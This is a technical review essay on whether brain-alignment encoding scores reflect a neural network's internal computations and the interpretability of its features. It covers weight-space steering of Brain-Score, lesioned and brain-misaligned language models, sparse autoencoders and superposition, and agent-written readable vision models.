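"What a network computes" can mean the output it gives for each input, such as a label for each photograph, or the internal steps that lead to that output. Two networks can give the same outputs through different steps, so interpreting a network requires knowing its internal steps.

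### Same outputs, different hidden layers

An encoding score is calculated from a hidden layer, but many different hidden layers can produce the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) identifies all such layers for linear networks with one hidden layer. Some differ only by a rotation, which leaves a ridge regression score unchanged. Others carry information that the output never uses, which can change the score.

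For example, the inputs to the three networks below are objects that vary in colour and size, with each property coded as 1 or −1. The scores are for noiseless voxels and a regression without a penalty.

| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output | $R^2$, colour voxel | $R^2$, size voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Always 0 | Colour | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Colour | Size | Colour | 1 | 1 |
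| 3 | Colour | Size | Size | 1 | 1 |

Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every object, but Network 2 predicts the size voxel and Network 1 doesn't. Networks 2 and 3 give different outputs but have identical scores. So we can't tell whether two networks give the same outputs by comparing their scores.

Braun and colleagues also found that much of this freedom disappears when a network has to tolerate noise in its weights. Suppose the weight from hidden unit 2 to the output drifts from 0 to 0.1. Network 1 still outputs colour, but Network 2 now outputs colour plus a tenth of size. A network that has to tolerate such noise therefore does better without the unused information. They proved that such networks need hidden layers whose pattern of similarities is fixed by the task, whereas tolerating noisy inputs or generalising well imposes no such limit. They found the same in simulations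 with nonlinear networks. A high score could therefore reflect more than shared outputs, because a brain and a network could resemble each other if both had to be robust in this way.

### Moving the score while the outputs stay nearly fixed

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, showed that large trained networks have a similar freedom. Their method changes a network's weights while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. It measures the drift in the outputs as

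$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original network's output for image $x$ and $f_\theta(x)$ is the changed network's output. The average runs over a fixed set of images.

Some combinations of weight changes, called flat directions, barely affect this drift. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and both start at 1. Raising both to 1.1 changes the output by 21 per cent. Raising $a$ to 1.1 and lowering $b$ to 0.9 changes it by only 1 per cent, although the hidden unit between them becomes 10 per cent more active. In a large network, the flat directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$) with eigenvalues near zero.

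To steer a network towards a higher or lower brain score, the method repeats these steps:

1. Calculate which change in the weights would move the score fastest.
2. Shrink the parts of that change that would alter the outputs. A part along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1/(1+\lambda/\mu)$, where $\mu$ sets how flat a direction must be. A perfectly flat direction keeps its full size, and one with $\lambda = 99\mu$ keeps 1 per cent.
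3. Take a small step in the resulting direction.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the outputs back towards the original ones.
5. Reject the step if the outputs have still drifted too far. Otherwise, recalculate the flat directions from the new position.

Huang and colleagues applied this to image networks and Brain-Score, using the benchmark's recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex. Brain-Score fits a partial least squares regression with 25 components, tests its predictions on held-out images, and divides the resulting score by a noise ceiling. Because that procedure is hard to differentiate, they used a simpler ridge regression score to guide the optimization and the official score to measure the result.

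| Comparison | Range of official scores |
|---|---|
| Top leaderboard model, images and sites used for steering | 0.101 (0.618 to 0.719) |
| Top leaderboard model, unseen images and sites | 0.039 |
| Smaller network, ViT-S/16, held-out images | 0.081 (0.546 to 0.627) |
| Seven trained architectures | 0.074 |

The steered networks gave the same top label as the original on at least 94 per cent of images. Huang and colleagues conclude that the range of scores within one network matches or exceeds the gap between architectures. For the top model, this holds only on the data used for steering. On unseen images and sites, its range is about half that gap, so much of the larger range was probably regional overfitting. Steering also barely changed the scores for V1, V2 and V4, so the network didn't become more or less brain-like in general. But even a range of 0.039 can reorder models whose scores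 differ by a few hundredths.

A related experiment suggests that the changed networks were not simply damaged. When Huang and colleagues steered ViT-S/16 away from its original representation, its accuracy on a standard test fell by less than 1 percentage point, but its features became less similar to the original's than an untrained network's features are. Adding enough random noise to the weights to lower accuracy by the same amount left the features almost unchanged (similarity above 0.98, where 1 is identical). They report this check for networks steered by similarity, not for those steered by brain score.

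The ranges also come from a deliberate search in both directions, and ordinary training may produce much smaller differences. In a simple memory task, separately trained networks had similar representations, but the steered networks' representations were very different from theirs. The result is therefore most worrying for networks selected or tuned for their brain scores.

The experiment rules out reading the score as a measure of the network's outputs. It doesn't show that the score is unaffected by the network's internal steps, because steering changed those steps and the score may have responded to the change.

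Applying the result to fMRI is an inference, because the recordings came from electrodes in macaques and the reported scores came from partial least squares. The inference is plausible because the freedom to change the score lies in the network, and because Huang and colleagues steered a ridge regression score of the kind that fMRI studies use. But voxels pool many neurons and are noisier, so the range of scores for human voxels could be smaller or larger. Measuring it would require repeating the experiment on fMRI data.

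### A known network in place of the brain

If the score follows internal structure, it should identify a network whose structure researchers already know. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the activations of an artificial network and checking which of six candidate networks predicted them best. The candidates included AlexNet, two other convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, whose recurrent connections feed activity back into the same layer.

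The right answer was always among the candidates. The target and its matching candidate had the same design and training images but different random starting weights, except in one case, where they were identical. The responses contained no noise. For each layer of the target, Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units, used ridge regression to predict their responses from each candidate, and ranked the candidates by median correlation.

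The correct design scored highest for most layers, but another design scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Someone studying ResNet18 as if it were a brain could have concluded that it was closest to CORnet-S and had recurrent connections, although it has none. In other layers, the correct design's lead was not statistically significant. Han and colleagues report results for each layer but give no overall success rate.

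Several things contributed to the errors. One was the choice of images. To compare image sets, they calculated how far the correct design stood out:

$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} - \bar{s}_{\text{others}}}{s_{\text{correct}} + \bar{s}_{\text{others}}} .$$

If the correct design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the value is (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.14. Natural photographs and images of objects gave higher values than images of texture and noise, even for early layers. This matters because Brain-Score used texture and noise images for V1 and V2. But the texture and noise set had only 135 images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the others, so part of the difference may come from the amount of data.

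The number of recorded units also mattered. With centred kernel alignment, which fits no weights, the correct design always scored highest, but sometimes only narrowly. Its lead grew when the comparison used every unit in the target layer instead of a sample. The experiment did not simulate the pooling of neurons within each voxel, so it is unclear whether fMRI would gain the same advantage by covering a whole region.

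The broader differences between designs were harder to detect. Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image, while transformers can combine information from any parts of it. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as predictors of three target networks, excluding any predictor identical to the target. The scores of the two groups overlapped in most layers. With regression, the groups did not differ significantly in three layers of one target, six of another and one of the third. Networks of different designs that learn from the same photographs may end up with similar features. Their similar regression scores would then be correct, but the scores still could not be used to infer a network's design.

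AlexNet also predicted macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A candidate with the brain's design may therefore not score much higher than today's networks, and probably none of the candidates has that design.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* compares how a network's scores vary across brain regions with the pattern obtained from brain data. This method separated models that had similar scores within a single region. But the method still compares activity, and different internal steps could produce the same pattern.

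### Language models that researchers broke or misaligned

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the parts of six language models that make the score high. They used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. When they set to zero about 1 per cent of the weights that were important across languages, the average encoding correlation fell by 60 per cent.

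The lesion also destroyed the model's ability to handle language. In one model, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. We would expect a model that can no longer predict text to have a lower brain score, so the drop doesn't show that the removed weights had a counterpart in the brain. It may be more surprising that, on average, the lesioned models kept about 40 per cent of their correlation. Cui and colleagues also tested random lesions, but these could distinguish a loss of alignment from general damage only if they harmed language ability as badly.

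Lesioning the weights important for a single language had a more selective effect. It mainly lowered the encoding scores for people who spoke that language, while the models continued to work overall. Even so, a model with damaged English weights may simply produce poorer features for an English story.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to avoid this problem by lowering the brain score while preserving language modelling. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and scans of eight people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter and six reading Moth Radio Hour stories.

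Each model had two outputs, one that predicted words as usual and one that predicted activity in the reader's voxels. The voxel output was trained to predict as well as it could, but the training signal it sent back to the rest of the model was reversed. The model therefore learned to make its features less useful for predicting brain activity.

The study had three important controls:

- **Shuffled scans:** Comparison models went through the same training with the scans in the wrong order, so their features had no consistent link to the scans that training could remove.
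- **Matched language modelling:** Merlin and Toneva kept a pair of models only if the two did not differ significantly at predicting words in held-out parts of the text.
- **A successful manipulation:** They also required the misaligned model to predict the brain significantly worse than its comparison model. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants gave pairs that met both conditions.

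They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other language skills. Overall, the comparison models won significantly more often than the misaligned ones. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama on both sets of scans. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the Moth stories, where the training had removed less alignment. Averaged over models and datasets, the differences within individual areas such as grammar and meaning were not significant.

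Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for language competence. The controls do rule out some kinds of damage. Ordinary retraining can't explain the difference, because both models in each pair were retrained. A complete collapse like the one in the lesion study can't explain it either.

But the controls don't rule out damage from erasing useful information. To make voxels unpredictable, a model has to discard whatever predicts them, which may include sentence length, word meaning and grammatical structure. The language tests measure many of the same properties, including sentence length. Shuffled scans don't require the comparison model to discard this information. The misaligned model could therefore do worse because it lost linguistic information, whether or not the brain represents that information in the same way.

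The evidence that the models match in language modelling is also limited, because they were compared only on text from the same chapter or stories, and a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that two models are equally good. The tests used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. A poor result shows that the property became harder to predict from the activations, but the model may still write and understand language just as well.

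A stronger control would replace the voxels with artificial signals, built from random mixtures of the model's own features, that the original model predicts as well as it predicts the voxels. If erasing these signals reduced performance on the language tests just as much, the loss would come from erasing information in general. If erasing the brain signals reduced it more, that would be evidence that alignment with the brain plays a special role.

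Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These models won more often than the shuffled-scan models in every setting. They did better than the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings but worse in others. This makes it hard to tell how much of their advantage over the shuffled-scan models came from learning about the brain and how much from weaknesses in that comparison group.

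Like the steering experiment on image networks, the study changed how well a network predicts the brain while its performance on the training task stayed about as good. The losses on the language tests suggest that information that predicts voxels is often useful for language, but they don't show that language competence requires resemblance to the brain.

### Testing a correspondence by perturbation

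In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle propose testing whether a system uses the information that an encoding model finds. Researchers would first specify a readout, meaning which signals later stages receive and how those stages combine them. They would then disturb those signals and check whether behaviour changes as the readout predicts.

A small case study shows why this check could add information that the score doesn't provide. Prince and colleagues used two regressions to predict the average response of one person's fusiform face area from a late layer of AlexNet. One was ordinary ridge regression, and the other allowed only positive weights and favoured a small number of them. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 held-out photographs about equally well.

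For each regression, they silenced the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell in each of 1,000 categories. The drops for the two regressions had a correlation of only 0.149. Several of the categories worst affected under the sparse, positive regression had photographs that often contained faces, such as trombones and balance beams, while those worst affected under ridge regression included container ships and poles. Two encoding models with similar scores therefore led to very different predictions about what the region is for.

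The difference may come partly from choosing the units by their regression weights, which are an unreliable guide to importance. The case study covers only one region in one person, and it disturbed the network but not the brain. It shows that the regressions give different results, but not which result is correct for the brain.

That requires disturbing the brain as well. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes such an experiment. The researchers gave a network a module that simulates how an electrical current affects nearby tissue. For each candidate site in the visual cortex, they generated a sequence of seven images designed to change the site's activity gradually, and simulated the effect of stimulating that site. They then used the images to test whether real stimulation would shift the animal's choices in the direction the site was tuned to.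 A network could fail this test even if it predicted the site's ordinary responses well.

Prince and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are costly and difficult, and that magnetic stimulation and studies of brain injuries, which can be done in people, are too. Researchers with only fMRI data can still run the network half of the test. They can fit several regressions that score equally well, silence the units or directions each one relies on, and compare the effects with those of silencing random units. If the effects differ widely between regressions, the score does not determine which parts of the network correspond to the region.

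## Checking whether the score follows how interpretable the features are

Steering and lesion experiments change what a network computes, but they don't show whether the score changes with how easily people can describe the features. To test that, researchers need to compare how well feature spaces that differ in readability predict the same brain recordings. Some create these spaces by rewriting a network's layer with a sparse autoencoder, and others write readable features from scratch.

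### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as sparse features $\mathbf{z}$ and then rebuilds the activations from them. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, use the version

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} ,$$

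where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to bring the rebuilt activations $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to the originals. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then the pattern of unit activity that one feature contributes. Other versions set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the rest.

The purpose is to undo superposition. Suppose a layer stores four features in two units, and every photograph shows either a face, a car, a tree or a written word. Suppose also that a voxel responds only to faces.

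| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recorded signal | Prediction from the two units | Prediction from four sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Car | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Word | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

An autoencoder can separate the features by setting negative values to zero. It gets the face feature from unit 1's positive values and the car feature from its negative values, after flipping their sign. This works only if faces and cars rarely appear together, because they would cancel out in a photograph with both, leaving unit 1 at zero.

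Least squares on the two units gives an $R^2$ of 0.67, because any weight that raises the prediction for faces lowers it for cars. With the four sparse features, $R^2$ is 1. A sparse autoencoder can therefore change the score, unlike a rotation, which leaves a ridge score unchanged. It can do this because it sets negative values to zero. Without that step, each feature would be a weighted sum of the units, which a regression can already form.

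### Sparse features that predict language responses as well as dense ones

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* compares a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b with two sparse versions of it, using scans of eight people who each heard 200 sentences. The original, or dense, layer has 2,304 units. One autoencoder rewrites it as about 16,400 features. The other, a Matryoshka autoencoder, uses about 32,000 features in five nested sets. The first 128 features must roughly rebuild the layer by themselves, and each later set corrects some of the remaining error, so the features run from general to specific.

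For each voxel, the researchers used the lasso to select a few features and then fitted a ridge regression to them. They always included the sentence's surprisal as a predictor, which measures how improbable its words are under the language model. In all four groups of voxels, the Matryoshka features predicted responses to new sentences about as well as the dense units did, with an average of 18 features per voxel. The other autoencoder's features did somewhat worse.

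If the sparse features are easier to interpret, then two versions of the same layer got nearly the same score despite differing in interpretability. You couldn't tell from the scores alone which version was more interpretable.

The lasso also selected the dense units, and its results depend on the choice of units. A ridge regression on all 2,304 units might have given the dense layer a different score. But a higher score for the dense layer would mean that the less readable features scored better, which would not be evidence that the score rises with readability.

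Surprisal alone predicted voxels that respond to hard-to-process sentences as well as either version of the layer did. The same was true in the middle frontal gyrus, one of five language regions in the study. A good score in these areas is therefore no evidence that the rest of the layer is interpretable.

Even where the Matryoshka features helped predict brain activity, the regressions for the language regions selected only 828 of the roughly 32,000 at least once. Only about a third of the 32,000 were active for any of the 200 sentences. The 128 most general features predicted brain activity better than all the others combined. So even perfect labels for the features that predict brain activity would leave most of the layer undescribed.

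### Checking the feature labels

The researchers labelled features by hand after looking at the text that activated each one most strongly. Feature 79, for example, responds to descriptions of places and scenes. The regressions selected it for 156 of the 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences, and it lowered the predicted response in those 156. Feature 40, which responds to informal talk about emotions and relationships, raised the predicted response in 144 of the 160. Both results agree with an earlier study of these voxels that used human ratings of the sentences.

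The researchers also split the sentences in half and repeated the selection in each half. For the voxels that prefer abstract or concrete sentences, 11 of the 15 most frequently selected features were the same in both halves. The selections for individual voxels were less stable. On average, only about a fifth of the features selected in either half were selected in both. This check shows which features the regression selects reliably, but a reliably selected feature could still have the wrong label.

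Features 44 and 71 show how a label can mislead. They activate on the first token of a sentence, so a person who looked only at the strongest examples might label them "start of sentence". But the regression uses each feature's average over the sentence, which falls as the number of tokens rises. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained rarer words, which the model splits into several tokens.

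A stronger check used voxels that the earlier study couldn't explain. A group of 32 such voxels shared ten features, mostly about people, emotions and pronouns. The researchers then looked for the same profile in 1,490 other unexplained voxels, which could be anywhere in the left hemisphere. In five of the eight people, 80.3 per cent of the matching voxels lay in an area associated with reasoning about other people's thoughts, compared with 23.3 per cent of voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs. The profile was not clear in the other three people. The location supports the "people" label, although the researchers didn't separately test these participants for that kind of reasoning.

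None of these checks tested whether people could use the labels to predict when a feature would be active in new sentences. The labels are plausible, and several are consistent with the brain data, but the accuracy of the labels is still unmeasured.

### Features defined by questions

Another approach is to name the features before fitting a regression. In 2024, Benara and colleagues proposed representing text by a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, the answer to "Does this sentence mention a place?" becomes one column of the feature space.

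*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* includes this method as a comparison. Two language models answered 29 questions about each sentence, one of them under two sets of instructions, and the researchers averaged the three answers to each question. These averages predicted responses in the language regions less well than the sparse autoencoder features did, even though a question is easier to understand than a feature that someone has to label afterwards.

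The question method has only 29 columns in this comparison, and Benara and co-workers chose those questions in earlier fMRI work, so questions written for these sentences might do better. A clear question also doesn't guarantee a clear feature, because the column contains a language model's answers. If the model often misjudges whether a sentence mentions a place, the column for that question measures something else.

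### Matching single features to voxels

Mao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six image networks. They compared each feature with individual voxels, using the responses of eight people to thousands of photographs. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is the same as Pearson's correlation here because they had rescaled both sets of values to a mean of zero and equal variance.

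The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.762, but the average over people of each voxel's best match was 0.243, or about 6 per cent of the variance. Most of that average reflects a real relation between the networks' features and the voxels. Each layer had 16 times as many features as units, so some good matches could have occurred by chance, but with 9,000 photographs, the best match among 150,000 independent noise features would reach only about 0.05.

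The similarities don't show that sparseness produced the match, because Mao and colleagues compared the voxels with the features' values before the step that sets negative values to zero. At that point each feature is a weighted sum of the layer's units, and most of the values are not zero. Showing that the autoencoder found especially brain-like directions would require its features to match voxels better than the same number of random weighted sums do.

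Mao and colleagues checked what selected features represent by looking at the five photographs that most strongly activated each one. Features matched to brain regions for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded to those same categories. Five photographs can suggest a label for a feature, but they don't show how it responds to the thousands of others.

High similarity also didn't guarantee that the matched features preserved the differences between brain regions. Mao and colleagues compared the voxel groupings produced by the matched features with those produced by the weights of a trained encoding model. Of the six networks, a CLIP network had the highest average similarity to the voxels (0.233) but the lowest agreement between the two groupings (0.188). MAE had nearly the same similarity (0.225) but an agreement of 0.501. Mao and colleagues treated the encoding weights as the ground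 truth, which is questionable because fitted weights can be a poor guide to what a voxel represents.

### How superposition lowers measured alignment

Two networks can contain the same features and still look different because each combines the features into units differently. The network in the table above stores faces against cars and trees against words. Suppose a second network stores faces against trees and cars against words. No unit in one network correlates above 0.5 with any unit in the other, and predicting one network's units from the other's by regression gives an $R^2$ of 0.5. If autoencoders recover the four features from each network, the features match perfectly.

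Longon and colleagues found this effect in small networks. They trained pairs of networks, each starting from different random weights, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair packed their shared features differently. Comparing sparse features instead of units made the match much closer for the networks with 16 and 32 units but worse for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks had stored different features.

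Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived how large the effect should be. They write a network's activations as $\mathbf{y} = A\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ contains $n$ features and the matrix $A$ mixes them into $m$ units, with $m$ smaller than $n$. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the similarity of networks $a$ and $b$ under RSA or centred kernel alignment is approximately

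$$\frac{\text{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\text{Tr}(G_b^2)}} , \qquad G = A^\top A .$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the two networks above, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is 8, so the similarity is 0.5 even though they share every feature. The similarity depends on both which features each network has and how it mixes them.

If two networks randomly and independently mix the same $n$ features into $m$ units, their similarity is close to $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. With 100 units and 1,000 features, it would be about 0.09. The features may still be fully recoverable if few are active at once. The number of units needed to recover them grows in proportion to $k \ln(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of active features. With 10 active features out of 1,000, this expression is about 46.

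Superposition can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one network has separate units for faces, cars and trees, and another has separate units for faces, cars and words. They share only two features, but the same formula gives them a similarity of 0.67, higher than the score for the two networks that share all four features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations, where less compressed networks scored higher despite sharing fewer features.

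They also trained autoencoders to recover the features. One network's recovered features predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly as long as there were enough units, while predictions from the raw activations got worse with compression. Autoencoders that had no access to the true features made up part of this drop in prediction quality.

The derivation suggests that a low brain score might reflect how the network packs its features rather than which features it has. But the derivation assumes a linear mixture of well-defined features, and we don't know whether the brain uses superposition.

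### Do disentangled features fit the brain better?

Longon and colleagues tested this on two image networks, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using scans of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. They used ridge regression to predict voxel responses in higher visual areas, first from the units of a late layer and then from sparse autoencoder features of the same layer. They didn't need an autoencoder for the brain data, because a regression can combine separate features into whatever mixture a voxel responds to.

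The sparse features raised the score by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer in the person whose scores are reported in detail. The other three people showed similar patterns. The autoencoders were trained only on the networks' activations, so they could not have been fitted to the brain recordings. This is the best evidence that an encoding score and interpretability can rise together, and superposition is a possible reason why they would.

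However, Longon and colleagues didn't measure whether people could interpret the features in these two networks. They relied on earlier findings that sparse features are often easier to interpret than units. They also acknowledge that the autoencoder might construct new features instead of separating existing ones.

Extra dimensions could produce the same gain. In the four-photograph example, suppose we add one column that takes 0.94 times unit 1 plus 0.34 times unit 2 and sets negative results to zero. It is 0.94 for faces, 0.34 for trees and 0 for cars and words. With this column and the original two units, the regression predicts the face voxel perfectly, and $R^2$ rises from 0.67 to 1. But the new column is another mixture of faces and trees, and is no easier to name than the original units.

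To control for this, Longon and colleagues used autoencoders of the same design with random weights. But the gains of 13.9 and 3.5 per cent are measured against the original units, so they don't show how much of the improvement a random autoencoder would give. The gain from disentangling is the difference in score between trained and random autoencoders with the same number of features, sparsity and regression.

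Extra columns don't always help. In the language study, about 32,000 Matryoshka features did no better than 2,304 dense units. But that study used the lasso and a different kind of network, so it can't show what caused the gain in vision. Sparse features can also lose information. In a middle layer of ResNet50, they made two separately trained copies of the network look less alike.

### A vision model written by hand

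Mehta and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by having an AI agent write a vision model from readable parts, as in their story experiment. The agent revised its program over 600 rounds, using encoding scores from five people who saw 25,052 photographs in total. The agent wasn't allowed to train the features.

The agent recovered a classical model of early vision within nine rounds. The model used Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular orientation and size, and divided each response by the activity around it. The final program has 865 lines and produces 9,996 features from 14 computations, which include measures of colour contrast, how sharply a contour bends, and which image properties occur together.

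On the Natural Scenes Dataset, which the agent hadn't used, the hand-written model had a correlation of 0.443 in early visual cortex, matching AlexNet. In ventral visual cortex it reached 0.317, compared with 0.391 for AlexNet and 0.256 for the best of seven classical models. So in early areas the score couldn't distinguish a program that people can read from a trained network that is much harder to read. The network scored higher in ventral areas, but a better program might close that gap, so the result doesn't mean that readable features must do worse there.

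It was also unclear which features mattered, even though they were readable. One computation, the average brightness pattern in each part of the image, supplied 38 per cent of the prediction in V1. But removing it and refitting the regression lowered the squared correlation by only 1.5 per cent of its value, because other computations could predict nearly the same responses.

To measure interpretability, Mehta and colleagues asked a language model to summarise the program in 185 words. They then asked four new sessions of the same model to rebuild the program from the summary alone. The table compares the results on the original five people. The last two columns show how closely each model's predicted responses matched those of the original program, before and after removing what the classical edge filters predict.

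| Model | Encoding score | Correlation with original predictions | After removing edge-filter predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.488 | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuilt programs | 0.451 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| AlexNet, second convolutional layer | 0.461 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Classical edge filters | 0.430 | 0.80 | – |

The rebuilt programs kept 92 per cent of the original score, but this overstates how much the summary conveyed. Classical edge filters already scored 0.430, and the rebuilt programs recovered only 37 per cent of the original's gain over them. The AlexNet layer scored higher than the rebuilt programs without using the summary. The last two columns give better evidence, because they show that the rebuilt programs' predictions were closer to the original's than AlexNet's were. The rebuilt programs resembled one another even more closely once the edge-filter predictions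 were removed (0.77 to 0.83), so they reflect a shared reading of the summary that differs from the actual code.

Mehta and colleagues repeated the test on earlier versions of the program. Between rounds 87 and 600, the original score rose from 0.467 to 0.488 and the code grew from 373 to 865 lines. Programs rebuilt from summaries of up to 200 words scored between 0.445 and 0.470 throughout, so the short summaries captured little of the improvement.

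A readable model can also narrowly beat a language network. After Mehta and colleagues removed the scan edges that had inflated earlier scores on the story recordings, the agent wrote a model that sorts words into 43 categories, such as animals and perception. It reached a correlation of 0.0851, compared with 0.0826 for GPT-2 XL. That lead was measured in one person, on stories for which the agent had received scores over 3,949 rounds, so some of it may be overfitting.

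### How far to trust the measures of interpretability

Rebuilding is a stricter test than labelling because a vague description leaves the rebuilder without enough information. But in Mehta and colleagues' tests, a language model wrote the summaries and rebuilt the programs. The model may fill gaps with textbook knowledge that many readers lack, so success doesn't show that a person could rebuild the program. Mehta and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each revision was understandable. Such judgments can help find obscure code, but they are weaker evidence than a successful rebuild.

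A rebuilding test therefore needs a control in which the language model gets the task but no description. Mehta and colleagues included one in a related experiment on sounds that used electrodes on and in the brain. Predictions from programs rebuilt from a description correlated with the original's at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.50 for programs written without one. The description helped, but much of the agreement came from what the language model had already learned about the task.

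For a sparse autoencoder, a comparable test would give people the labels and ask them to predict each feature's activation for new sentences or images. Researchers should repeat the test with the original units and with random mixtures, using labels written by the same procedure. They could then measure readability and the encoding score separately in many layers and networks, and check whether the two rise together after controlling for the number of features. They should include features that the brain regressions never select, because a test limited to the selected ones would provide little evidence about the rest of the layer.
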